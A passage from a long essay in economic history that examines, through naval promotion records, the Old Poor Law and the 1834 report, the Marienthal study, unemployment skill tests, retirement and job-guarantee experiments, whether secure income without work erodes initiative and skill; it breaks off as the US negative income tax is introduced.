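Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, assembled the records of 5,848 officers between 1690 and 1849. They compared captains who had a family tie to the head of the navy when they were promoted to that rank with captains who had none. The connected captains went on to capture or destroy more enemy ships, even when Voth and Xu accounted for each captain's ship and his place in the line of battle. In chance encounters between single ships, they won more often because fewer of their fights were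 indecisive. Voth and Xu suggest that admirals knew their relatives' abilities better than other men's, and that most used this knowledge to promote good officers. Under admirals who favoured relatives simply for being relatives, the connected captains did worse.

Voth and Xu (2025) later found, in *Legacy on Deck*, that the sons of naval officers, including sons whose patrons had died, captured a third more enemy ships than other officers. Some of this difference is due to selection, because successful officers' sons were more likely to join the navy and win promotion. Most naval families also lived on pay and prize money, so their income depended on work. Even so, the result is the opposite of what Ibn Khaldun would have predicted for families with inherited prestige, perhaps because these sons learned at sea by doing the same work as their fathers.

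### Falling rents and a wider vote

From about 1880 Britain's landowners lost much of their wealth and political power. The losses depended more on what a family owned than on how able or energetic it was. Railways and steamships had brought cheap American grain to Europe, and the English price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894. Farm rents fell by roughly a quarter on average, and by more in the wheat counties of the south-east, where working tenant farmers also went bankrupt. Meanwhile, dukes who owned coal mines or building land in London grew richer without working any harder.

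Some owners made matters worse by borrowing heavily and spending more than they received in rent. But until an act of 1882, family settlements often prevented owners from selling land, so they did not always choose to respond slowly. Death duties followed in 1894 and rose steeply during and after the First World War.

Landowners lost office mainly because the rules of politics changed. The Reform Act of 1884 gave the vote to most male farm labourers, elected councils replaced magistrates in governing the counties in 1889, and the House of Lords lost its absolute veto over most legislation in 1911. Voters can dismiss a capable government because they want different policies. They elected many former magistrates to the first county councils, which suggests either that they thought these men competent or that habits of deference had survived. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British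 Aristocracy* (1990) follows the change over a century. It was slow in the highest offices, and the last prime minister to govern from the Lords, Lord Salisbury, left office in 1902.

Falling rents and wider suffrage probably explain most of the decline, though nobody can measure each cause's share exactly. Rents would have fallen under even the most diligent landlords, and wider suffrage would have brought in new men however well the old ones governed. How landowners responded is better evidence of their initiative. By the late 1890s about a quarter of peers held company directorships. Some did real work, but many companies wanted little more from them than a title on the prospectus, much as foreign traders in the Gulf would later pay citizens for the use of their names.

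### Scientists with private incomes

Many of those who did difficult work without needing the money were scientists. Robert Boyle, a son of the very rich Earl of Cork, published experiments with an air pump in 1660 and later the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume. Henry Cavendish, a grandson of two dukes, identified hydrogen as a distinct gas in 1766 and in the 1790s measured the density of the Earth to within about 1 percent of the modern figure. Charles Darwin, who never held a paid post as a scientist, spent eight years studying barnacles.

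Darwin wrote in his *Autobiography* that, as a medical student in Edinburgh, he became convinced his father would leave him enough to live on, and that this stopped him from making much effort to learn medicine. The first step of the five-step argument was therefore true of him, and so was non-acquisition, since he never became a doctor, but the second step was false because he found something harder to do.

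Boyle's case is less simple, because he was at the forefront of his subject but relied on paid assistants for part of the skill. One of them, Robert Hooke, built the air pump and became a great scientist himself. The historian Steven Shapin argued in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that such assistants did much of the practical work in Boyle's laboratory. Boyle decided what to investigate and what the results meant, but he might have struggled to repeat some of his own experiments alone.

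We cannot tell from three famous scientists how often wealthy people did similar work. That would require a count of everyone with a private income, including the thousands who left no trace, and no such count exists. In *English Men of Science* (1874), Francis Galton surveyed leading scientists about their backgrounds. Fewer than one in ten had a nobleman or private gentleman for a father, while about two in five were the sons of bankers, merchants or manufacturers. Because he surveyed only scientists, his figures don't show what most gentlemen did.

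Invented numbers show why both rates matter. Suppose that 40 of 20,000 men with private incomes do lasting scientific work, compared with 100 of 5 million other men. The rates are 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000, so the leisured men are a hundred times as likely to do such work, although 99.8 percent of them do not. An admirer of the leisured class could correctly cite the hundredfold advantage, and a critic the 99.8 percent. The advantage itself might come mostly from schooling or useful introductions, and only a little from free time.

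The women of these families had less choice. Universities and professions excluded them for most of the period, and relatives often opposed any serious occupation. In *Cassandra*, written in the early 1850s, Florence Nightingale complained that daughters of rich families had to spend their days on trivial social duties. For years, her own family resisted her wish to become a nurse. The idleness of these women, like that of the bannermen, is therefore poor evidence that wealth destroys initiative, because both groups were restricted in what work they could do.

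### Veblen, Keynes and Russell on leisure

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen defined leisure as time spent unproductively, though not necessarily idly, and argued that the rich used it to display their wealth. Since other people see only part of a gentleman's day, he needs lasting proof of his leisure, such as knowledge of Latin and Greek, elaborate manners, or expertise in horses and dogs. These are convincing because they take years to acquire, and someone who has to earn a living cannot spare the time.

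Veblen also attributed helplessness to rules of rank. He retold a story, probably a legend, about a king who sat too close to a fire and burned to death because the servant responsible for moving his chair was absent. In Veblen's telling, the king had lost no skill. Some aristocrats who never dressed themselves may likewise have been able to do so.

If Veblen was right, demanding activity replaces work, but people choose it partly because it is useless. This fits fox-hunting better than it fits Cavendish, who left much of his electrical research unpublished and so gained no prestige from it. Veblen wrote satire backed by anthropology, and he did not count how many rich people spent their time as he described.

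In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries might need to work only about 15 hours a week. He regarded the wealthy as an advance party for everyone else, and he was worried because he thought most of them had failed disastrously to find a good use for their freedom. But he limited this verdict to people with independent incomes and no associations, duties or ties, which would exclude a naval officer with a private income or a landowner who sat as a magistrate. He gave no figures to support this verdict, and he expected people to use leisure better once they had more experience of it.

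Bertrand Russell gave the leisured class much more credit, writing in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that it had "contributed nearly the whole of what we call civilization", including the arts and sciences. He also called it extraordinarily wasteful, because for every Darwin it produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen who thought about nothing more intelligent than fox-hunting and punishing poachers. Russell came from this class himself, as the grandson of the Lord John Russell to whom Gladstone had written in 1854. His praise is too generous, at least for science, given how few of Galton's scientists came from landed families.

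Keynes and Russell disagree less than they seem to. Keynes was judging the typical rich person, while Russell was adding up the achievements of the whole class, nearly all of which could have come from a few people. Mumford (2008), in *Russell's Defence of Idleness*, argues that Russell valued an active, productive life and was attacking overwork. Russell wanted a four-hour working day for everyone and more education, so that people would acquire the tastes to use their free time well. He guessed that at least 1 percent would spend it on work of public importance.

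Keynes, Russell and Veblen differ mainly on what would happen if everyone had leisure. Keynes relied on experience to teach people to use it well, and Russell relied on schooling. But Veblen's theory suggests that if everybody had time to learn Greek, it would no longer show rank, and people would look for something else their neighbours could not afford. None of the three could settle the question by studying the rich, who had grown up expecting leisure and had money to spend on it. Russell conceded that a man who had worked long hours all his life would be bored if he suddenly became idle. But he distrusted wealthy people who said the poor would not know what to do with free time. As a child, he had heard an old duchess object to new public holidays because the poor ought to work.

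## English poor relief and the report of 1834

The duchess's view that the poor ought to work had a long history in arguments over English poor relief. Acts of 1598 and 1601 made each parish tax its property owners and support people who could not support themselves. Historians call this system the Old Poor Law. According to *English Poor Laws* (Boyer, 2002), it mainly helped old people, orphans and widows until the middle of the eighteenth century. After that, growing numbers of able-bodied men in the south and east also claimed relief, and critics argued that relief was keeping them poor. These critics called long-term reliance on the parish "pauperism", and many later arguments about welfare dependency repeat theirs.

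### How the allowance worked

On 6 May 1795, when war and bad harvests had made bread expensive, Berkshire's magistrates met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland. They urged farmers to pay more, rather than fixing wages by law, and agreed a scale for topping up labourers' incomes out of parish taxes. Their resolution, which The Victorian Web reprints, tied the top-up to the price of a gallon loaf, which weighed nearly 4 kilograms. When the loaf cost 1 shilling (12 pence), a man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself, and 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and every other family member. For every extra penny on the loaf, he was to have another 3 pence for himself and 1 penny for each of the others.

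Suppose that the loaf costs 1s 4d and a labourer has a wife and two children. The scale allows him 4s for himself and 1s 10d for each of the other three, or 9s 6d altogether. The parish makes up the difference between this sum and what the family earns:

| Family's weekly earnings | Parish allowance | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 7s | 2s 6d | 9s 6d |
| 8s | 1s 6d | 9s 6d |
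| 9s | 6d | 9s 6d |
| 10s | nothing | 10s |

If a labourer raises his earnings from 7s to 8s, the parish cuts his allowance by a shilling and he is no better off. The parish also counts his wife's earnings from spinning. Since neither of them gains anything from extra work, the substitution effect is at its strongest.

The trap depended on bread prices and family size. If the loaf fell to a shilling, the allowance raised the same family's income only to 7s 6d, so a man who earned 8s kept every extra penny. With the loaf at 1s 4d, a single man was guaranteed only 4s, well below an ordinary farm wage. The magistrates limited the allowance to "poor and industrious" men who were trying to support themselves, so a labourer who refused work had no claim under the resolution.

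*Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) shows how common the trap was a generation later. In 81 of 261 rural parishes that reported their rates in 1832–33, a couple with three young children was guaranteed at least as much as a farm labourer earned outside harvest time. In Stradbroke, Suffolk, such a family was entitled to 12s 3d a week when labourers earned 8s. But in Ash, Kent, the guarantee was 9s and labourers earned 14s 3d.

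Even where parishes topped up wages, much of the money went to people who could not work. Todenham in Gloucestershire gave allowances to eight working labourers with at least four children each, but these allowances made up less than a fifth of the relief listed in the parish's return. Eleven widows received nearly twice as much as the labourers.

### The case that relief destroyed industry and foresight

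The clergyman Joseph Townsend made the main argument against relief in *A Dissertation on the Poor Laws* (1786), nine years before the Speenhamland meeting. He described an island where the numbers of goats and dogs adjusted to the supply of food, and he thought the number of poor people would do the same if the law did not feed them. He wrote of the poor that "it is only hunger which can spur and goad them" to work (quoted in Block and Somers, *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, 2003).

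Thomas Malthus extended this argument to foresight in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that people have less reason to save when they know the parish will support them, and that child allowances encourage them to marry before they can afford a family. In his view, the population then grows faster than the food supply, and in the long run the poor laws "create the poor which they maintain". Boyer notes in *Politics and Welfare* that Malthus wanted to end relief gradually by refusing it to anyone born after a certain date. Townsend and Malthus were criticising real practices, since parishes had helped able-bodied men before 1795, but they reasoned from assumptions about hunger and sexual desire and did not measure how labourers behaved.

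In 1830 and 1831 farm labourers across southern England rioted and smashed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The government appointed a Royal Commission on the poor laws in 1832, and two of its members, the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, wrote its report of 1834. They argued that relief to able-bodied men outside a workhouse tended to spread without limit, because people grew less ashamed of claiming it as they got used to it and saw others do the same. In their view, men who were sure of support became less skilled, diligent and honest, so each worker produced less. This reduced farmers' profits and eventually landowners' rents, which they claimed had fallen by half or more in many parishes.

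The most dramatic example in the Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834 was Cholesbury in Buckinghamshire. According to the report, parish officers there could no longer collect the poor rate in 1832, because landlords had given up their rents and farmers their tenancies. The rector, Mr Jeston, woke to find the poor outside his door asking for food. But wheat prices had been falling for most of the previous two decades, which could also ruin farmers, so this one parish cannot show whether idle labourers or low wheat prices did more of the damage.

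Senior and Chadwick wanted to keep relief because they thought a civilised society could not let people starve. They proposed a rule they called "less eligibility", under which life on relief would be less attractive than life on the lowest wage. Able-bodied people would receive help only in a workhouse, where they would have enough food but life would be monotonous and confined. Officials would no longer have to judge whether an applicant was lazy, because only people in real need would agree to enter. Senior and Chadwick expected this to restore the poor's industry and frugality, so they accepted the first four steps of the five-step argument but not the last.

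The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville made the same case in his *Memoir on Pauperism* (1835), after visiting England in 1833. He wanted to explain why one of Europe's richest countries supported about a sixth of its people, by his figures, on public charity. He argued that people work either because they must to live or because they want to live better, that most respond only to necessity, and that a legal right to relief removes it. He also thought that this right degraded claimants by making them admit their inferiority publicly, and that it destroyed the bond that private charity creates between rich and poor. A harsher workhouse would not meet this objection, since the people inside would still be claiming a right. But Tocqueville relied partly on the Commission's material, so his memoir adds little independent evidence.

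### The Commission's evidence

The Commission sent long questionnaires to parishes, and about a tenth replied. Local officials and clergymen wrote most of the answers, and investigators hardly ever questioned people receiving relief. The Commission printed the replies in thick appendices but barely analysed them. The historian R. H. Tawney later called the report "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical". The social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb also criticised its bias but still believed that topping up wages had done harm.

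This view lasted until the 1960s. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New*, Blaug (1963) observed that every authority he consulted agreed that the Old Poor Law had demoralised workers and lowered their wages. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined*, Blaug (1964) went back to the answers the Commission had collected and found no good evidence that relief had made farm workers less efficient, increased the population, or reduced wages and rents. He argued that parishes were dealing with unemployment and very low pay in a countryside that industrial growth had left behind.

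Taylor (1969), in *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, agreed that Blaug had exposed the weakness of the Commission's evidence, but warned against accepting his whole case. Blaug's claim that payments were too small to affect incentives does look too strong, given the 81 parishes where a man with three children could get as much from the guarantee as from his wage. Relief also reached many men of working age in some places. In Ardleigh, an Essex parish that spent more than most, at least 22 percent of men aged 15 to 59 received unemployment payments at some point in 1821.

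### Why farmers wanted their labourers on relief

George Boyer traces the unemployment payments to farmers' seasonal need for labour. Wheat needs many workers at harvest and few in winter, so grain farmers in the south and east had to keep labourers from leaving over the winter. They could pay a man all year, or pay him enough in summer to last the winter. The poor law gave them a cheaper option, which was to dismiss him in the autumn and let the parish support him until spring.

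Farmers saved money by laying off workers in winter because other taxpayers paid part of the workers' relief. If a laid-off man cost the parish £5 over the winter, and farmers who employed labourers paid 70 percent of the poor rate, then shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers would pay the remaining £1 10s, even though they would never employ him. Large farmers could vote for this arrangement because the law gave the biggest property holders up to six votes each in parish elections.

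Boyer tested his account on returns from 1832–33 and found relief was higher in parishes where farm work was more seasonal and where more of the taxpayers were farmers who hired labour. If he is right, many of the men the Commission thought relief had made idle were out of work because their employers had laid them off for the winter. Senior and Chadwick knew farmers did this but thought the farmers would lose in the end as their workers grew worse. Boyer points out that the earlier critics had not asked why parishes gave relief to able-bodied men.

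Clark and Page found that relief was also higher in south-eastern towns, where grain farmers had little say, at £0.78 a head compared with £0.25 in northern towns. Boyer's account doesn't easily explain this, so regional custom probably mattered as well as farmers' interests. Boyer also found that relief raised birth rates, which supports Malthus on that point. This is evidence that families responded to child allowances, but not that parents worked less or lost any skill.

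### Farm output and the use of the bread scale

Parishes used the bread scale much less than the Commission suggested. The Berkshire Record Office's *The Speenhamland System 1795* (2011) calls it one of many similar systems in England, but magistrates usually adopted such scales in years of high prices and dropped them afterwards. Block and Somers cite a sample of 16 parishes in Berkshire itself, none of which used the scale throughout the period up to 1834. They also cite figures from more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, where relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat. During the wartime food shortages, spending fell almost as soon as bread became cheaper. If relief were addictive, as Senior and Chadwick claimed, spending should have stayed high.

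Block and Somers also collect estimates of farm output. Wheat production roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men in English farming grew by about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831. Some of the extra wheat came from newly ploughed land, and the figures for the early years are rough. But even in the most sceptical estimate they report, output per worker held steady or rose slightly during the decades when relief was supposedly ruining labourers.

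Some complaints about work effort were probably true. Many parishes sent unemployed men round the local farms or required each farmer to employ a quota. Farmers told the Commission that these men worked badly and swore at anyone who complained, because they knew the parish would have to support them if they lost the job. Block and Somers accept that this may be partly true, but such workers also had no prospect of promotion or a permanent place, and might have worked hard in a job they could keep.

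They themselves attribute rural poverty to the loss of cottage industries such as spinning and to the long fall in farm prices after 1813. They blame part of that fall on the government's decision in 1819 to restore the pound to its prewar value in gold, which the economist David Ricardo had urged. They add that blaming the poor law protected the new science of economics from blame for this policy. The economic causes are well supported, but the political motive is harder to prove because Malthus had made the same charges against relief twenty years before.

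### Land rents after the reform

The new law of 1834 let Clark and Page test the Commission's economic claims directly. It grouped parishes into larger unions and restricted relief outside workhouses for able-bodied people. Many unions evaded the rules, but Boyer calculates that real spending per head still fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. The cuts were mainly in parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head before the reform, where average spending dropped from £1.07 to £0.68, while spending in the rest barely changed.

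Clark and Page reasoned that a farmer who pays less in poor rates can afford to pay more rent. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut in the rates should raise rents by about £1. If relief had also made labourers lazy and unskilled, rents should rise by more than £1, because farmers would also gain from better work. Using their fullest set of controls across 2,207 rural parishes, they estimated that rents rose by only about £0.25 for each £1 cut. They think the most likely reason is that relief had been taking the place of wages, so farmers had to pay their workers more once it was cut.

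The test has weak points. Clark and Page had to estimate rents before 1834 from individual plots of land, and a simpler version of the calculation gives a rise of £1.04, with a margin of error wide enough to allow for some damage from relief. The Commission also believed that relief kept surplus workers in the countryside, but in 6,948 parishes Clark and Page found no clear sign that larger cuts made people leave. In the published version of *Welfare reform, 1834*, Clark and Page (2019) again found no evidence of the social costs the reformers had alleged.

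Rents in 1842 can test Senior and Chadwick's promise that the new law would produce better workers, but they cannot rule out damage that takes a generation to repair. Nobody measured how well labourers ploughed or threshed before and after they went on relief, so the claim that relief destroyed their skill and character rests on what their employers and clergymen said about them. The claim that relief weakened the incentive to work is much better supported, but the problem came from the way parishes withdrew the allowance as earnings rose, not from security itself. A father in Stradbroke could gain little or nothing by earning another shilling, so some people very likely worked less.

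The Old Poor Law also does not show what happens to people whose needs are fully met. Relief averaged about £0.80 a year per inhabitant, compared with perhaps £8 of wage income per member of a labouring family.

### Polanyi's reading

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi, a socialist economic historian from Vienna, accepted that Speenhamland had degraded the rural poor, but he blamed the combination of wage top-ups and laws against trade unions. An employer could cut a man's pay from 8s to 7s, knowing that the parish would make up the shilling, and workers could not organise to stop him. Polanyi thought the same allowance might have raised wages if workers had had unions. He wanted to answer free-market economists who used Speenhamland as a warning against all government help for the poor.

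Marx and Engels had also blamed employers, and like Polanyi they relied on the Commission's picture of a ruined countryside. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half of Polanyi's manuscript in 1943 and wrote to him that Speenhamland had been much less widespread than he claimed. By the time the letter arrived, the manuscript had already gone to the publisher.

Later research supports Cole, and the timing of the fall in wages also counts against Polanyi. Boyer reports that labourers' real wages in 15 southern grain counties fell by 19 percent between the late 1760s and 1795, mostly before the magistrates met, and then stayed roughly level until 1824. Farmers also competed for good workers, who could often walk to a better-paid job in the next parish. Polanyi's book still gave opponents of guaranteed incomes a useful example, and an aide in Richard Nixon's White House circulated extracts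 from it during the American debate over welfare.

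## Lost work and lost skill, from Marienthal to recent measurements

The English commissioners of 1834 blamed relief for the idleness of men who had also lost their jobs, often for a whole winter at a time. If losing a job weakens people by itself, some of that idleness would have occurred no matter how the parish paid relief. The best-known early study of this possibility dates from the Great Depression, when researchers from Vienna went to a village where most families had lost their work at once.

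### Marienthal in the Depression

Marienthal had grown up around a single textile factory, which closed in stages during 1929 and early 1930. By the end of 1931 about three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief. Paul Lazarsfeld had wanted to study how workers used their leisure, but the socialist leader Otto Bauer told him that unemployment was the more urgent subject. Lazarsfeld, Marie Jahoda and Hans Zeisel published their results as *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933.

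Their team opened a file on every family and tried to be useful in the village, for instance by handing out second-hand clothes, so that people would talk freely. They also collected evidence that didn't depend on interviews. About 80 villagers filled in hourly time sheets. The researchers counted library loans and newspaper subscriptions, and they watched from a window and timed people walking along the main street.

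The villagers had more free time than before and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had dropped its small charge. Subscriptions to the main socialist daily fell by about 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, even though unemployed people could get it at a reduced price. A lighter paper lost only about a quarter of its subscribers. The village park ran wild, although hundreds of people had time to look after it. Many men could account for little on their time sheets besides getting up, eating at midday and going to bed.

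Many women had worked in the factory too, but they still had to cook, mend clothes and look after children, with less money to do it. When the researchers timed people walking, 18 of the 33 men went at only about 3 kilometres an hour, compared with 4 of the 17 women. Since husbands and wives shared the same poverty, this is the study's best evidence that losing a role mattered separately from losing income, although nobody had timed the same men before the factory closed.

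Poverty also mattered. The researchers sorted families into four groups by outlook, from the "unbroken", who still made plans, to the "apathetic", who had stopped trying. Monthly income, adjusted for family size, averaged 34 schillings among the unbroken and 19 among the apathetic. The researchers expected more families to become apathetic as their relief ran down and their clothes wore out. The relief rules also discouraged initiative, because villagers could lose their relief by taking odd jobs, as one man did for earning a little money with his harmonica.

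Poverty and the loss of a role therefore came together in Marienthal, so their effects cannot be separated. The unemployed also had only a meagre income that would soon stop, which is far from having their needs met without effort. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, cite a 1938 review of more than 100 Depression-era studies from elsewhere, which generally had similar findings: apathy, a loss of purpose, confidence and time structure, and little political radicalism. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: structured time, contact with others, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and regular activity.

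### Skill tests in Sweden, Greece and Germany

The Marienthal team measured how active people were but did not test their skills. A weaver who walked slowly and had stopped reading might have woven as well as ever if the factory had reopened. Researchers can find out whether skill fades by testing the same people before and after a period out of work.

In *Time out of work and skill depreciation*, Edin and Gustavsson (2005) used literacy tests that 622 Swedish adults took in 1994 and again in 1998. The tasks came from daily life, such as understanding a medicine label or instructions for adjusting a bicycle. At the time of the second test, 73 of the adults were out of work, and the longer they had been out, the more their scores had fallen. Edin and Gustavsson estimate that a year without work would move someone from the middle of the distribution to between the 44th and 45th percentiles.

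Selection is a problem here because people who were out of work in 1998 had already scored about 13 points lower in 1994, on a 500-point scale, than similar people who kept working. Edin and Gustavsson controlled for each person's 1994 score, but they could not rule out that some people lost their jobs because their skills were already declining.

The Greek teachers' waiting list avoids this problem because chance largely decided how long each teacher waited. In 22 high schools, Dinerstein and colleagues found that each extra year a teacher had spent without formal employment lowered pupils' examination scores by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Pupils were also 1.8 percentage points less likely to get into university. As a check, the researchers looked at teachers from the same kind of list who taught subjects outside the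 national examinations. Their waiting time had no measurable effect on pupils' scores in the examined subjects.

Part of the Greek loss came from teaching experience that people never gained. In data covering whole school districts, an extra year of waiting lowered scores by 0.068 standard deviations. When Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers with equal experience, the drop was 0.044. On these figures, missed practice caused roughly a third of the loss and skill decay caused the rest. More experienced teachers lost an estimated 17.2 percent of their skill a year, about four times the rate for inexperienced ones, though this estimate is less precise.

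The largest of these studies found no such decline. *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2023) followed Germans who had registered as unemployed in 2007 and 2008. Over three years, interviewers repeatedly gave them tests such as doing sums, recalling a list of ten words and naming as many animals as they could in a minute. Around 700 people were still unemployed at the six-month interview, 300 after a year and 150 after three years. Cohen and colleagues compared them with people who had found a job within two months and kept it, so that practice at the tests would affect both groups.

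The skills that predicted pay held steady or rose slightly, but pay fell. Germans who found work after six to twelve months took a pay cut of about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, and changes in measured skill could explain at most 28 percent of that cut. Among those out of work for 12 to 30 months, the cut was 28 percent, and skill could explain at most 6 percent of it. A fall in earnings is therefore poor evidence of a fall in competence. Employers may distrust applicants who have been out of work for a long time.

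Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans over 50 who had taken tests before losing their jobs. Their general skills did not change systematically in the ten years after they became unemployed.

### Why the results differ

The Swedish and German results conflict less than they seem to. Edin and Gustavsson calculate that the skill lost in a year out of work is worth about 0.5 to 1 percent of earnings. The German data rule out a loss worth more than about 1 percent after a year, so a loss as small as the Swedish one could have gone undetected. The comparison is rough because employers in the two countries reward skill differently, but neither result suggests that general abilities collapse.

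The Greek researchers used a narrower measure, how well people did a particular job. A mathematics teacher who has not taught for three years may remember word lists as well as ever but explain calculus badly. The German and American tests would not have detected that loss.

Age probably matters too. Most of the Greek evidence comes from people at the start of their careers. In Sweden, even people who worked throughout tended to score lower on the literacy test over time after about the age of 26, while younger workers improved. A young person who spends a year out of work may therefore miss learning that would otherwise have happened. This non-acquisition looks like decay when they are compared with people who kept working. Cohen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be a greater danger for the young, and they cite research in which unemployment early in a career was associated with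 weaker cognitive skills decades later.

The German results are less reassuring about initiative. Conscientiousness, patience, trust, willingness to take risks and readiness to return favours all fell by between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. None of these falls was statistically significant, and Cohen and colleagues gave them little weight because the traits had only weak links with earlier pay. That makes sense in a study of wages, but conscientiousness is closer to initiative than arithmetic is, and persistence may matter a great deal to people who have no employer. The older Americans also reported feeling more depressed, lonelier and less motivated after losing their jobs, but the interviewers did not count what they started or finished.

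### Retirement and memory

The people in these studies had mostly lost an income and were looking for another. Retirement is closer to having needs met without effort, because a pension provides an income after work ends, usually for life. Few pensioners expect to need their old skills again. In Ben-Porath's terms, a retiree has no years left in which a skill can earn anything.

Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis started the modern debate with *Mental Retirement* (2010). They compared the memory test scores of people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Each person heard ten words, repeated as many as possible, and tried again a few minutes later, for a maximum score of 20. Scores were lower in countries where more of this age group had retired. Because failing memory can also lead people to retire, they used differences in national pension ages to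 isolate the effect of leaving work. They estimated that retirement lowered the score by nearly 5 of the 20 points.

Their method assumes that pension ages affect memory only by changing when people retire. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello challenged this assumption in *Mental Retirement and Schooling* (2013). They showed that pension ages varied with how long people had spent at school, and schooling improves memory scores in old age. They concluded that a large part of the estimated effect came from ignoring schooling.

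Comparisons within one country avoid some of these national differences, but they have not settled the dispute. In *Does Retirement Affect Cognitive Functioning?*, Eric Bonsang, Stéphane Adam and Sergio Perelman (2012) used the ages at which Americans qualify for public pensions and found that retirement lowered memory scores after a delay. In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) used special early-retirement offers from American employers. They found no clear effect on men who had worked in white-collar jobs and, if anything, a benefit for those who had worked in manual jobs.

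In the panel of older Americans, the same tests that showed no decline after unemployment did show one after retirement. According to Cohen and colleagues, skills were level until people retired and then fell by an amount that would predict about 10 percent lower earnings. This shows that the tests can detect a decline, but it is weaker evidence that retirement caused the decline, because the comparison does not rely on pension rules or employers' offers. A stroke, for example, could both end a career and damage memory.

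A small, gradual effect for some retired people seems more likely than the huge one in the first estimates. If it is real, a secure income does not fully protect mental skill once the work stops. But the manual workers' results suggest that the effect depends on what the job demanded and what people do afterwards. Remembering ten words is also very different from the competence needed to run a farm or a ministry.

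### The job guarantee in Marienthal, 2020–24

Ninety years after the first study, Austria's public employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner helped design the programme as an experiment. They matched the 62 residents who had been unemployed for more than nine months in September 2020 in pairs by age, health, education and similar characteristics. They chose one member of each pair at random to start four months before the other.

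Participants trained for about eight weeks and could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, at the minimum wage for their occupation. The enterprise restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. It fitted the jobs to people's health and hours, and participants came up with some of the projects themselves.

In February 2021 the first group was in work and the second was still waiting. Kasy and Lehner asked both groups about the benefits of work that Jahoda had identified, as well as about money worries. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which higher is better. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large by chance if the programme had no effect:

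| Benefit | Waiting group | First group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.442 | 0.641 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.615 | 0.753 | 0.029 |
| Activity | 0.555 | 0.667 | 0.057 |
| Social interaction | 0.569 | 0.654 | 0.123 |
| Collective purpose | 0.553 | 0.616 | 0.157 |
| Time structure | 0.670 | 0.721 | 0.173 |

Every score rose, and the average of the six rose by 0.108, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Taken separately, the evidence is suggestive for activity and weak for time structure. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Kasy and Lehner call the improvement in time structure large in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), but their 2025 estimate does not support this.

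Nearly a third of the overall gain came from easier finances. Participants' average income rose from 888 to 1,280 euros a month, so they gained both money and a role in 2020, as workers had lost both in 1930. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two in an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh, reported in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They gave some Rohingya refugees weekly cash and others paid work of equal value. Work improved well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees have few other ways to occupy themselves, so the gap may be smaller for people with more options.

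The Austrian programme is also relevant to the last step of the five-step argument, that people do not recover. Its first participants had spent, on average, more than four of the previous ten years unemployed. Accepting a job was voluntary, but everyone who was offered one after the training accepted. Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, who had no guarantee, and found that the overall benefits of work were still higher among participants in 2022. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for those in the other towns.

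Most of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Days in ordinary jobs without a subsidy rose from 169 to 198, and days of self-employment from 8 to 17. Long unemployment had therefore not destroyed people's readiness to work, but few became fully independent of the programme. Nobody tested their job skills. Some may have relearned what they had lost, while others may have managed because the enterprise had adapted the job.

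Knowing they would qualify for a guaranteed job after nine months did not seem to make newly unemployed residents search less. Kasy and Lehner found that in each of the first nine months of unemployment, people in Gramatneusiedl moved into work at a higher rate than people in comparable towns.

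## The American argument over welfare dependency since 1968

The commissioners of 1834 had no comparison group of similar families without relief. In 1968 the United States government began to create such groups deliberately, in the first large randomised experiments in economics. Its main cash welfare programme was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which mostly supported single mothers. The number of people on it rose from about 3 million in 1960 to nearly 11 million in 1972. Munnell's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* lists the usual complaints that American welfare discouraged work, undermined the family and perpetuated dependence.

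The economists James Tobin, on the left, and Milton Friedman, on the right, favoured a simpler system called a negative income tax. The government would guarantee every poor family an income and gradually reduce its payments as the family earned more. Many politicians feared that people would stop working, and the experiments were meant to measure how much less they would work.

### The negative income tax experiments

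A negative income tax has two main settings. The guarantee, G, is what a family receives if it earns nothing. The withdrawal rate, t, is the share of each earned dollar that the government takes back. A family that earns E therefore ends up with:

income = G + (1 − t) × E

The payment reaches zero when earnings equal G / t. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, give the example of a family with a guarantee of $22,200 a year, in 2013 dollars, and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent. Here is what that family would have, before other taxes, at this rate and at 80 percent:

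| Family's earnings | Income at 50 percent | Income at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
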